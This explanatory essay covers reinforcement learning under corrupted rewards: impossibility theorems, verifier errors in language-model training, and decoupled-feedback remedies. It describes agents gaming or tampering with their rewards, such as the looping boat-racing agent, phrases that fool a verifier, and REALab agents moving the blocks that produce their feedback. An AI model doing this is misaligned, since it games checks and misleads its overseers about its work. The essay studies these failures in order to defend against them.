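# Learning from corrupted rewards: what reinforcement learning theory proves and how far it applies to language models

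## How rewards drive learning and how they can be wrong

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a system, called the agent, by reward. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number (the reward) that scores what it did, and changes its behaviour to increase later rewards. Engineers train game-playing programs, robots and language models this way. The reward comes from a source such as a sensor or a program that marks answers, and that source can make mistakes. The agent gets no other information about what its designer wants, so it learns from mistaken rewards as readily as from correct ones. Whether it can still learn the intended task depends mostly on what kind of mistakes the source makes.

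### A robot with a faulty sensor

A house robot works in a hall, a kitchen and a shower room. The room it is in is its state. At each step it takes an action, either staying where it is or walking to another room. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, which may involve chance ("from the hall, go to the kitchen with probability 0.7"). The designer values a step in the kitchen at 0.8 because there are dishes to wash. A step in the hall, which needs some sweeping, is worth 0.3, and a step in the shower room is worth 0.

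A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. In the standard account, which Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) follows, the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. In this apartment, the robot receives 1 for every step in the shower room, where the designer would give 0. The true reward is the one the designer intends, and the observed reward is the one the learner receives. Reward corruption is any mismatch between them, whatever its cause. There is no mismatch in the hall and the kitchen,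 where the sensor works.

Regret is the true reward that a policy loses compared with the best policy for the actual environment. Over ten steps starting from the hall, a robot that walks to the kitchen and stays there earns 10 × 0.8 = 8. A robot that walks to the shower and stays there earns 0, so its regret is 8, even though its sensor readings add up to 10, the maximum. This standard is demanding because the best policy is chosen with knowledge of which readings are false.

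The bandit, named after slot machines, is a simpler setting with only one state. The agent picks one of several actions, receives a reward, and faces the same choice again. If someone carries the robot back to the hall every morning and it picks one room for the day, the robot faces a bandit with three arms. In a contextual bandit, the situation changes from round to round, but the agent's earlier actions don't affect it. Murphy's example is an advertising system, where the web page is the context and the choice of advertisement is the action.

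### The policy gradient

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. OpenAI's *Vanilla Policy Gradient*, a tutorial page, describes the idea as pushing up the probabilities of actions that lead to higher return (the sum of rewards) and pushing down the others. For one action and its reward, the update is

Δθ = α · (r − b) · ∇ log πθ(a | s)

Here θ represents the policy's adjustable parameters, of which a language model has billions, and α sets the size of the step. The policy takes action a in state s with probability πθ(a | s), and moving the parameters in the direction of the gradient ∇ log πθ(a | s) makes that action more likely. The reward is r, and b is a baseline, usually an average of recent rewards. The update makes the action more likely if the advantage, r − b, is positive and less likely if it is negative.

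Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the baseline reduces the variance of the updates, which otherwise vary widely from sample to sample. The baseline does not change the average update. Probabilities must sum to one, so the effects of adding the same constant to every action's reward cancel out on average.

Suppose the robot starts by choosing each of the three rooms with equal probability. Its observed rewards are 0.3 in the hall, 0.8 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower, which average 0.7. The advantages are therefore −0.4, +0.1 and +0.3, and training pushes towards the shower three times as hard as towards the kitchen. With the true rewards, only the kitchen would have a positive advantage.

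Once the robot chooses the shower on nine mornings out of ten and the kitchen on the tenth, the average observed reward is 0.98, and the kitchen's advantage has become −0.18. Training now makes the robot less likely to choose the kitchen, the one action the designer wanted, although the sensor there has worked correctly throughout. A false reward in one place can distort what the robot learns from correct rewards elsewhere, because the policy gradient compares each action's reward with the average.

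### Training a language model with a verifier

A language model is a policy over text. The prompt serves as the state and the response as the action. The model writes its response piece by piece, but many implementations treat the whole response as a single action, which makes the training problem close to a contextual bandit.

In the older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a reward model, a second network trained on people's judgements of responses. *Tulu 3* (Lambert et al., 2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for a variant that replaces the reward model with a verifier, a program or model that checks responses automatically. To train its reasoning model R1, the company DeepSeek-AI (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025) had the model put its final answer to a mathematics problem in a box, where a rule could compare it with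 the known answer. It checked solutions to programming problems with a compiler and a fixed set of test cases. DeepSeek-AI did not use learned reward models for these tasks because it had seen their weaknesses exploited during large-scale training.

When accepted responses receive a reward of 1 and rejected ones receive 0, training maximises the probability of acceptance. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, write the objective this way, averaged over prompts and sampled responses. Correctness affects the objective only to the extent that the verifier detects it.

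DeepSeek-AI trained R1 with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which needs no separate network to estimate a baseline. The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, the verifier scores them, and each response gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the rewards in the group. The update then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. GRPO also clips the update, so that one batch cannot move the policy too far, and it usually includes a KL penalty, a charge for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. Some variants leave out the division by the standard deviation. For R1 the groups had 16 responses, but eight are enough to show the arithmetic.

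Say that two of eight responses to a mathematics problem are correct and that the verifier makes no mistake. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct response gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. (Software that computes the standard deviation by dividing by seven instead of eight gives +1.62 and −0.54. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate.) The same calculation gives the advantages when the verifier errs:

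| Responses the verifier accepts | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The two correct ones | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| The two correct ones and one wrong one | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Only one of the two correct ones | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| One wrong one, in a group with no correct response | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| All eight, or none | 0 | 0 |

When the verifier accepts one wrong response, that response's advantage rises from −0.58 to +1.29, and the two correct responses are reinforced less strongly. The row for a group with no correct response is probably the most worrying. A perfect verifier would reject all eight responses, every advantage would be zero, and the model would learn nothing from the prompt. If the verifier mistakenly accepts one, that wrong response gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight. Such groups are more common on harder prompts. A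 model that solves a problem one time in four gets all eight responses wrong about 10% of the time, and a model that solves it one time in a hundred does so about 92% of the time.

### Measuring a verifier's mistakes

For a checked answer, the true reward is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not, but the designer must choose what counts as correct. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) points out that a designer who cares about valid reasoning should count a right answer reached through flawed steps as wrong. Under that definition, a verifier that looks only at the final answer makes more mistakes. Errors can come from a wrong answer key, the software that extracts the answer, or the check itself. They can also arise because the model is able to alter the verifier's files.

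Two numbers describe the mistakes. The false positive rate is the share of wrong responses that the verifier accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of correct responses that it rejects. Youden's index, J, combines them:

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) uses J to measure how well a verifier distinguishes correct responses from wrong ones. J is the acceptance rate among correct responses minus the acceptance rate among wrong ones. A perfect verifier has J = 1. A verifier that decides by coin toss has J = 0, and so does one that accepts everything. When J is negative, wrong responses pass more often than correct ones, and a verifier that gets every case wrong has J = −1.

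A verifier that accepts 10% of wrong responses and rejects 20% of correct ones has J = 0.7. If 100 of 1,000 responses to hard problems are correct, it accepts 80 of the correct ones and 90 of the 900 wrong ones, so more than half of the responses it rewards are wrong. J doesn't depend on how often the model succeeds, and swapping the two error rates doesn't change it.

### Four kinds of corruption

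Error rates also leave out what the errors depend on, which determines whether more data will help. Four kinds of corruption matter here, listed from easiest to hardest to learn from: zero-mean noise, random flips, systematic errors, and adversarial changes within a budget. Each is harder than the one before because the learner can assume less about the errors. Harder kinds don't always do more harm, since an adversary with a tiny budget may do less than the sensor in the shower.

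With zero-mean noise, the observed reward is the true reward plus an error that averages to zero for every state and action. Suppose the kitchen sensor reads 0.6 or 1.0 with equal chance. One reading is misleading, but the average of 100 independent readings typically lies within about 0.02 of the true 0.8, and the average of 10,000 within about 0.002. The policy gradient multiplies the reward by a direction, so an error with mean zero adds a push with mean zero. The noise makes learning slower without changing where it is heading. (In GRPO this is only roughly true, because the noise also enters the standard deviation.)

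Language models used as judges are a common source of such noise, because their output involves random sampling and their ratings therefore vary from one call to the next. When DeepSeek-AI collected comparisons for a reward model of helpfulness, it had its judge compare each pair of responses four times and averaged the results. It also shuffled which response came first. If a judge consistently favours the first response, shuffling turns that bias into noise, which averaging can reduce. Averaging would not remove a bias towards longer responses, however many times the comparison was repeated. DeepSeek-AI addressed that bias separately by keeping preferred and rejected responses comparable in length across the data set.

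Random flips are reward errors that depend only on the true reward and on chance. They may look like more of the same noise, but they do not average to zero. The error on a correct response can only be downwards and the error on a wrong one can only be upwards. With the error rates of 10% and 20% from above, a correct response earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.1. Repeating the check a thousand times would only establish those two figures more exactly. In general,

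average observed reward = false positive rate + J × true reward

so flips shift the reward and shrink the gap between right and wrong. As long as J is positive the order survives, and correct responses still earn more on average. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, describe flips by a reward confusion matrix, a table giving the probability of each observed reward for each true one. For rewards of 0 and 1 the determinant of that matrix is J.

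Flaky tests, which pass or fail at random although nobody has changed the code, are the usual source of random reward errors in programming tasks. *AgentAssay* (2026) cites research that attributes 2–16% of test failures in large software projects to them. Typical causes include the order in which a program runs through a set and hidden conversions between time zones. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) describes a filter that runs each training task's reference solution three times and keeps the task only if the results agree. This filter is coarse, because if a test suite fails a correct solution one time in ten, three independent runs will still agree about 73% of the time. The errors are also not entirely random, since code that depends on set order will fail more often than code that does not, and a policy could learn the difference.

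Systematic errors depend on features of the prompt or the response. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them from random errors, whose rates stay fixed throughout training. The rates of systematic errors can change because the model may learn to trigger or avoid them. For example, a verifier might wrongly accept any response that contains a certain phrase but make no other errors. If 1% of the model's wrong responses contain the phrase, the false positive rate is 1%. If training teaches the model to use the phrase every time, the rate rises to 100% and J falls from 0.99 to 0, even though the verifier hasn't changed. Averaging repeated checks doesn't help, because the same response gets the same false score each time.

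The shower is an error of this kind, and Everitt and colleagues prove their impossibility theorem for corruption that is also fixed for each state. In language-model training, such errors commonly come from a checker that is too strict about format. A program that compares strings may reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2", and Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, found mathematics checkers rejecting equivalent answers over whitespace and punctuation. A model can easily avoid these false negatives by writing answers the way the checker expects. False positives are more dangerous because they reward the failure itself, for instance when code passes the available tests but fails on inputs that those tests omit.

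Adversarial changes come from someone who chooses which rewards to alter, perhaps after watching how the learner behaves. A corruption budget caps the total amount, or the fraction, of feedback that this adversary can alter. Without a cap, the adversary could make the feedback show anything. Everitt and colleagues mention a deceived supervisor and a hijacked reward channel as ways evaluations can go wrong, and public ratings are clearly vulnerable to both. A company that trains a chatbot on its users' votes takes votes from strangers, some of whom may want the model to praise a product. The corruption budget is then the share of votes those people control.

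An adversary with a small budget can cause large losses by using it early. Suppose the robot ignores the shower, tries the hall and the kitchen ten times each, and then stays with whichever looks better. An adversary who lowers each of the ten kitchen readings from 0.8 to 0.2 uses 6 units of its budget and makes the kitchen look worse than the hall. The robot then settles in the hall and loses 0.5 per step, or 500 units over the next thousand steps. A robot that kept sampling both rooms would be harder to mislead, since after 100 visits a total budget of 6 can shift the kitchen's average by at most 0.06. Continued sampling doesn't remove the error if the cap is instead on the fraction of readings altered. An adversary who may alter a tenth of the readings in each room can keep every average wrong by up to 0.1 for as long as training lasts.

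## The impossibility theorem for corrupt-reward decision processes

Averaging readings and continuing to sample both rely on some knowledge of the errors. Everitt and colleagues proved that without any such knowledge, every learner does badly in some environment, however long it trains.

### The model

A corrupt-reward MDP (CRMDP) is a Markov decision process with one extra part, a corruption function C. There are finitely many states, actions and possible rewards, and every reward lies between 0 and 1. If R(s) is the true reward in state s, the observed reward there is

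R̂(s) = C(s, R(s))

In the house robot example, C turns every true reward into 1 in the shower and leaves rewards unchanged in the kitchen. The agent always knows which state it is in. Corruption is deterministic, so revisiting a state reveals nothing new about its reward.

The agent knows only that its environment belongs to some class of CRMDPs. A policy can choose each action using the whole history of states, actions and observed rewards, so every learning algorithm counts as a policy. The worst-case regret of a policy is its largest regret in any environment of the class.

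Assuming fixed corruption and a visible state makes an impossibility result stronger, because a policy that fails against fixed corruption also fails in any larger class of problems that also includes corruption that changes over time.

### The theorem and its proof

Suppose the possible rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and the class contains every true reward function and every corruption function. Then for every policy, every starting state and every number of steps,

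worst-case regret of the policy ≥ ½ × the largest worst-case regret of any policy

Everitt and colleagues call this a no-free-lunch theorem, after similar results about optimisation. The proof pairs each environment with a mirrored one.

1. Take any environment with true reward R and corruption function C. In its mirror image, the true reward is R⁻(s) = 1 − R(s) and the corruption function is C⁻(s, x) = C(s, 1 − x). The class contains all such functions, so it contains the mirrored environment.
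2. Both environments produce the same observed rewards, since C⁻(s, R⁻(s)) = C(s, 1 − (1 − R(s))) = C(s, R(s)). The policy sees the same histories with the same probabilities, so it behaves the same way in both.
3. The two true rewards add up to 1 in every state. A policy that expects to earn G over t steps in the original environment therefore expects t − G in the mirrored one.
4. Let M and m be the most and the least that any policy can earn in the original. The policy's regret there is M − G. In the mirrored environment the best possible total is t − m, so the regret is (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m.
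5. The two regrets add up to M − m, whatever the policy does, so the larger one is at least half of M − m. That difference is also the regret of the worst possible policy in the original environment. Applying the argument to the environment with the largest M − m gives the theorem.

In a numerical example, an apartment has only a kitchen and a shower room, and the robot can choose either room at each of ten steps.

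| | Kitchen | Shower |
|---|---|---|
| Observed reward in both environments | 0.8 | 1 |
| True reward in the original | 0.8 | 0 |
| True reward in the mirror image | 0.2 | 1 |

If the robot spends k steps in the kitchen, it earns 0.8k in the original apartment, where the best total is 8, so its regret is 8 − 0.8k. In the mirrored apartment it earns 0.2k + (10 − k) = 10 − 0.8k, and the best total is 10, so its regret is 0.8k.

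| Steps in the kitchen | Regret in the original | Regret in the mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 8 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 0 | 8 | 0 |

Every row adds up to 8. A person who knows what a shower is for would reject the mirrored apartment, but the robot has only its readings. Everitt and colleagues point out that if the robot avoids the shower and bakes cakes instead, the reward for cakes might be the corrupt one.

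The class also contains environments in which one room is worth 1 and the other 0. Over ten steps, M − m is 10 in these environments, so every policy has a worst-case regret of at least 5. Over a thousand steps, this lower bound is 500. The bound grows in proportion to time, whereas a good learner with accurate rewards loses less per step as it gains experience.

### What the factor of two allows

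A robot that always goes to the kitchen can lose all 10. A robot that chooses its room by tossing a coin at each step spends half its time in the better room on average, so its expected loss is at most 5. The factor of two allows no greater improvement, and the coin-tossing robot achieves it without using its sensor.

The advantage shrinks with more rooms. If three rooms all have the same reading, at least one of them gets no more than a third of the robot's time, and that room may be the only one worth anything. Every policy can therefore lose at least two thirds of the maximum, or at least 1 − 1/n of it with n rooms. The theorem's one half is thus exact for two freely accessible rooms but understates the worst-case loss for more.

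In their conclusions, Everitt and colleagues state the result more loosely: without some assumption about the corruption, no agent can outperform a random agent. In the apartment this is true if the random agent chooses each room equally often, but it is false in general for an agent that picks its actions at random. Suppose the robot has ten actions, nine of which lead to the shower and one to the kitchen. If it picks actions at random, it spends an average of nine steps out of ten in the shower, and its expected loss is 9 if only the kitchen has any value. A robot that tosses a coin between the two rooms never has an expected loss above 5, so it outperforms the random agent, though by less than a factor of two.

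Both versions are about the worst case. A robot that relies on its sensor does well in any apartment where the sensor works, and the theorem doesn't imply that such apartments are rare. But the robot can't determine from its rewards whether the sensor works.

### Few corrupt states and many good ones

Arbitrary corruption is an extreme assumption, so Everitt and colleagues then limit it. Some states are safe, meaning the designers have ensured that the reward there is correct, as they might in their own laboratory. The others are risky, and at most q of them are corrupt. The limit is on the number of corrupt states rather than the size of each error because the errors in their examples, such as the shower, are large.

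The environment is also easy by assumption. The agent can get from any state to any other, and it can stay in any state. Good states are plentiful. For every threshold δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ, so at least half of the risky states have a true reward of 0.5 or more.

Everitt and colleagues then considered two idealised agents. One maximises the observed reward it expects to receive. The other is Bayesian. It starts with a prior probability for every CRMDP in the class, updates those probabilities as it learns, and maximises the true reward it expects. Because it treats observed rewards as evidence, it can avoid a state that it believes to be corrupt. Even so, they proved that for any q of at least 2 there are classes of easy environments in which both agents have a worst-case regret per step that approaches 1 − 1/n, where n is the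 number of risky states and the largest conceivable regret per step is 1.

The construction is easiest to follow with ten risky states, any of which the agent can reach in one step. The possible rewards are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The observed reward is 0.1 in state 1, 0.2 in state 2, and so on up to 1 in state 10. Any safe states have a true reward of 0.1, which the agent observes correctly but which is the lowest reward possible.

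Suppose that after visiting every state, the Bayesian agent prefers state 10. Another environment gives exactly the same readings, but in it state 10 is really worth 0.1 and state 1 is really worth 1. Only two states are corrupt, and there are as many good states as before because the two rewards have swapped places. In that environment the agent stays in state 10 forever and earns 0.1 per step when it could earn 1, so its regret is 0.9, or 1 − 1/10. A second state must be corrupt because the condition on good states requires at least one of the ten to be worth 1, and state 10 no longer is.

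Distrusting high readings doesn't solve the problem. If the prior leads the agent to favour state 7, that state may really be worth 0.1 while state 1 is worth 1. If the prior leads it to favour state 1, the agent can lose 0.9 per step even without corruption, because the readings may be correct and it disbelieves them. With 1,000 risky states, two corrupt ones are enough to cause a regret of 0.999, even though 99.8% of the readings are correct and the agent knows that almost all of them must be.

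The proof for the Bayesian agent requires only that the prior leave the agent with a single favourite after it has seen all the readings. Almost every prior does, but some highly uniform ones do not.

The main objection is that a Bayesian agent aims to do well on average, while this result concerns its worst-case environment. If two of the ten states were corrupted at random, state 10 would be one of them only 20% of the time. But the corruption an agent encounters is often not random, because an agent that looks for high readings tends to find the inflated ones. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, an agent trained on a boat-racing game circled in a small lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, scoring highly but losing every race.

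"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" gives two ways to improve on these agents: giving the agent feedback about states it is not in, and having it choose at random among the high-scoring states instead of always taking the top one.

### When two reward functions can safely differ

The agents above fail because they don't know how the observed reward relates to the true one. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), whose conference version is called *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues set that uncertainty aside and studied two fixed reward functions. They call the two functions hackable on a set of policies if one policy in the set earns more observed reward than another but less true reward. Otherwise, the functions are unhackable on that set.

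Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies, two reward functions are unhackable in only two cases. Either one of them gives every policy the same value, or both rank all policies identically, which the paper calls equivalence. The abstract mentions only the first case, a constant reward function, which makes the result sound more restrictive than it is. Random flips with a positive J, for instance, fall under the second case, because on average they only shift and shrink the rewards.

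Deliberate simplifications usually fall under neither. Suppose an engineer replaces the house robot's faulty sensor with one that reads 1 in the kitchen and 0 everywhere else. The true rewards have not changed, so the new sensor omits only the value of sweeping the hall. If the robot must pick one room and stay there, the two rewards never conflict. Now let it divide its time:

| Policy | Observed reward per step | True reward per step |
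|---|---|---|
| Always the hall | 0 | 0.3 |
| Kitchen 20%, shower 80% | 0.2 | 0.16 |

Moving from the first policy to the second raises the observed reward and cuts the true reward almost in half.

The proof relies on a policy's value being linear in its visit counts, which record how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. The value is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the corresponding reward. Each reward function therefore defines a direction in the space of visit counts along which value increases. If two reward functions have different directions, some small change of policy increases value under one and decreases it under the other. The set of all policies allows every such change, so only reward functions with the same direction, and hence the same ranking of policies, avoid this conflict.

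The theorem still holds if one considers only policies that are nearly optimal for the observed reward, or only nearly deterministic policies, because each set contains policies that can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set.

Skalse and colleagues proved that on a finite set of policies, every reward function has an unhackable partner that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. For example, if there are only two policies and the true reward ranks one above the other, a second reward function can only agree with that order, reverse it or rank them equally, so no such partner exists.

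Even with finitely many policies, a particular simplification of the reward may be hackable. In another example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot decides which of three rooms to clean, and the designer gives it a reward of 1 for each. If the true values of cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 2, the designer's reward is unhackable. If the kitchen's true value is 3, the reward is hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom earns more reward than cleaning only the kitchen (2 versus 1) but has less true value (2.5 versus 3).

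Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It ignores how much true reward could be lost and how likely training is to find the two conflicting policies. If the observed reward is always within 0.01 of the true reward, the pair may well be hackable, yet maximising the observed reward loses at most 0.02 of true reward per step. Their theorem rules out a guarantee for nearly all pairs of reward functions, but it doesn't show that training on a hackable reward will go wrong.

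### Whether the theorem is trivial

If any true reward can produce any observed reward, the observed rewards carry no information about the true one, and an agent can't learn from them. Everitt and colleagues say the no-free-lunch theorem is "not surprising" for this reason, but they consider it useful because it encourages researchers to state precisely how the observed reward relates to the true one.

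That answer seems fair, and the Bayesian result strengthens it. The result assumes that errors are rare, that good states are common and that the agent knows both facts. These assumptions are strong and sound sensible, but they still allow two environments that produce the same readings and call for opposite behaviour. An assumption about corruption helps only if it rules out such pairs, and assuming that most rewards are correct may not.

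A common way around no-free-lunch theorems is to prefer simple explanations. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) examined this remedy for the related problem of inferring people's goals from their behaviour. Behaviour depends on both a person's goals and how well the person pursues them, so the same behaviour could come from the opposite goals pursued in exactly the wrong way. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this explanation is about as simple as the sensible one. The mirrored environments seem similar in this respect, since describing one only requires describing the original and adding an instruction to replace every true reward r with 1 − r. A preference for simplicity might slightly favour the accurate sensor from the start, but no later reading would confirm or correct that preference.

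Some information from outside the reward channel can distinguish the two environments, provided we also make an assumption about the errors. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) shows this with a small game. One of two buttons gives a point, and a scorekeeper reports the result of each press. After the fourth round the reports reverse. Either the other button now gives the point, or the scorekeeper has begun to report the opposite of every result. Both explanations predict the same reports in every later round. A single independently verified result from one of those rounds shows which explanation is right, because the rules say that a scorekeeper who starts misreporting does so in every round from then on. A CRMDP with arbitrary corruption has no such rule, so a verified reward in the kitchen would reveal nothing about the shower. Moya and colleagues prove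 a counterpart for language-model training, where the training records can be identical under different assumptions about which accepted responses are correct.

A learner must also draw the right conclusion from the extra information. Nik Khah put the verified result into prompts for several language models, which had to answer with one letter and no written reasoning. Qwen2.5-72B, an older open model, identified a misreporting scorekeeper every time. But it also judged the scorekeeper to be misreporting in 38% of cases where the payouts had not moved and the reports were accurate.

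## Feedback about states the agent is not in

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot's only evidence about the shower's reward is the sensor reading it gets in the shower, and it cannot check that reading against any from the kitchen or the hall. Everitt and colleagues call such states self-observing. Their first remedy is to let the agent learn about a state while it is somewhere else. For example, while the robot is in the kitchen, it could ask a person what a step in the shower is worth.

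### Cross-checking one state from another

In a CRMDP with decoupled feedback, an agent in state s receives a pair consisting of a randomly chosen state s′ and an observed reward for it, R̂ₛ(s′). The reward is blank if the agent can't learn about s′ from s. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which the reward is blank for every state except s.

Corruption now depends on the state where the agent receives the feedback. Any feedback it receives in a corrupt state may be wrong, but all feedback it receives in other states is correct, whichever state the feedback is about. As before, some states may be safe, and at most q of the others are corrupt.

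Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with two states and rewards of 0 or 1. The agent knows that at most one state is corrupt. Each pair in the table gives the reward of state 1, then state 2.

| | Feedback in state 1 | Feedback in state 2 | Possible true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled feedback | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Ordinary rewards | (0, blank) | (blank, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |

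The agent knows that the two states are not both corrupt. With decoupled feedback, it can conclude that the true rewards are (0, 1), because any other answer would require both states to be corrupt. With ordinary rewards, it can rule out only (1, 0), because either reading could be false and the agent can't use one to check the other.

The agent in the first row benefits because the two states agree. If the feedback in state 2 were (0, 0), the agent could infer that one of the states is corrupt, but it would need feedback from a third state to identify which one.

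### When the agent can learn the true reward

Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent can learn the whole true reward function in a finite expected time if it can get from any state to any other and each state meets at least one of two conditions:

- the agent can observe its reward from a safe state, or
- the agent can observe its reward from more than 2q states.

An observation of a state's reward is correct by assumption if the agent makes it from a safe state. If the agent has no such observation, it takes a majority vote among the ones it has. At most q of these are wrong, so if there are more than 2q, more than q are correct. The correct observations all agree, so the vote gives the true reward.

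With q = 1, three rooms are enough. Suppose the robot can ask about every room from every room, and the faulty equipment in the shower turns every answer into 1:

| Where the robot asks | Hall | Kitchen | Shower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Shower | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 |

The agent in the proof explores by walking at random until it has received feedback about every state from every state. Its expected time is at most

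4D × |A|²ᴰ × |S|³

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. D is the diameter, the expected number of steps between the two states that are hardest to travel between, using the best route. For the three rooms, with three actions and a diameter of 1, the bound is 972 steps. For 100 states, four actions and a diameter of 10, it is about 4 × 10¹⁹. The bound is exponential in the diameter because the proof waits for random moves to happen to follow the right route. An agent that learned the map and planned its journeys should need far less time, so the bound is better read as a proof that learning finishes than as an estimate of how long it takes.

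Once the agent knows the true rewards, it faces an ordinary MDP. Everitt and colleagues have it switch to UCRL2, a standard algorithm whose regret grows roughly with the square root of time, so the regret per step falls towards zero. They then show that regret per step also falls towards zero for the Bayesian agent that maximises expected true reward. This agent minimises regret averaged over its prior. If it kept losing a fixed amount per step in any environment it considered possible, its average regret would eventually exceed that of exploring first and then running UCRL2, which contradicts the fact that it minimises average regret.

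In the example with ten risky states, two of them corrupt, this same Bayesian agent could lose 0.9 per step forever. If it can observe every state from each of the ten, the correct observations outnumber the false ones by at least eight to two. The limit on q is still essential, because if every state may be corrupt, all of them may produce the same false observation, and the impossibility theorem applies again.

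### Which kinds of feedback qualify

Ordinary rewards meet the conditions only if there is no corruption. Everitt and colleagues consider three alternatives. One is a form of semi-supervised reinforcement learning in which a person occasionally gives the agent a careful evaluation of some situation. The agent can receive these evaluations in the laboratory, which the designers can make safe, so the first condition is realistic. Another is to learn values from stories. A story can describe almost any state, and an agent can hear one almost anywhere, so the second condition is realistic too. An agent might find a place where it hears only stories that praise it, but stories from elsewhere would outnumber them.

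Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is less secure. The agent infers the true reward by watching the actions of a person who knows it. An action mainly gives evidence about the rewards of states that can soon follow it, so the agent may get evidence about a given state's reward from too few other states.

Everitt and colleagues construct an example of failure with two rooms. The agent can go to either room by itself or let the person decide, but the person's choice makes a difference only in room 2. Whenever the agent lets the person decide there, it sees the person try to stay, but half the time they end up in room 1. The person may prefer room 2 and succeed in staying only half the time. Or the person may prefer room 1 and try to leave, which also works half the time, while the agent misperceives the attempt because room 2 is corrupt. The agent would observe the same things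 under either explanation. If it thinks corruption is unlikely, it will settle in room 2, and if the second explanation is true, its regret is as large as possible. The example is more contrived than a faulty shower sensor, and Everitt and colleagues accept that CIRL agents may be less vulnerable than ordinary ones.

### Decoupled approval

A neural network that controls a robot or writes text can't visit every state and take a vote on each state's reward. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) adapts decoupled feedback to such networks by decoupling the action instead of the state, so the agent takes one action and gets feedback about another.

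The feedback is approval, a supervisor's rating of an action that already takes its long-term consequences into account. The agent therefore only has to maximise the next rating, with no planning ahead. Each step of the policy-gradient version goes as follows:

1. In state s, draw an action a from the policy. Separately, draw a query k from the same policy.
2. Carry out a, which leads to a new state s′.
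3. Receive the supervisor's approval of k, plus any corruption c(s′) present in the new state.
4. Update the policy by Δθ = α · (approval of k + c(s′)) · ∇ log πθ(k | s).

Setting k equal to a turns this back into ordinary training on approval.

Suppose the robot can sweep the hall, which the supervisor rates 1, or press a button on the scoring console, which the supervisor rates 0. The button adds 10 to the next score, whatever that score is about. The robot currently does each half the time.

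| Average score received for | Sweeping | Pressing the button |
|---|---|---|
| The action taken | 1 | 10 |
| A separately drawn query | 1 + 5 = 6 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

In the first row, training pushes the robot towards the button. In the second, the button is still pressed half the time, but this raises the scores of both queries equally, so sweeping stays ahead by the true difference of 1. The corruption adds the term E[c(s′) · ∇ log πθ(k | s)] to the average update. Because k and a are drawn independently, this equals E[c(s′)] · E[∇ log πθ(k | s)], and the second factor is zero for the same reason that a baseline does not change the average update. The corruption does make individual updates noisier.

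The supervisor doesn't need to recognise the button or know that it exists, which matters if the agent may find ways of tampering that nobody has thought of. But the proof assumes that corruption adds the same amount to the score of every query. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandising actions, which raise the score only for queries about themselves.

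Suppose the button instead makes the console add 10 only to the rating of button-pressing. If the robot presses it with probability p, a query about pressing scores 10p on average, while a query about sweeping scores 1. Training therefore makes pressing more likely when p is above 0.1 and less likely when p is below 0.1. Uesato and colleagues similarly suspect that decoupled approval still works when self-aggrandising actions are rare enough, but they leave the proof to future work.

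### Experiments with movable rewards

Most simulators deliver the reward through a channel the agent can't touch, so they can't show tampering. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated 3D world without such a channel. The feedback is the distance between two blocks on the floor, which the agent can push, carry or throw. Moving one block falsifies the next reading, and moving the other falsifies all later ones.

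Uesato and colleagues trained agents there to collect apples. Each small apple is worth 1. A large apple behind a door is worth 10 but ends the episode, so the best plan is to take the small ones first. They said tampering had occurred in an episode if the reading was ever off by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
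| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary rewards through a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |

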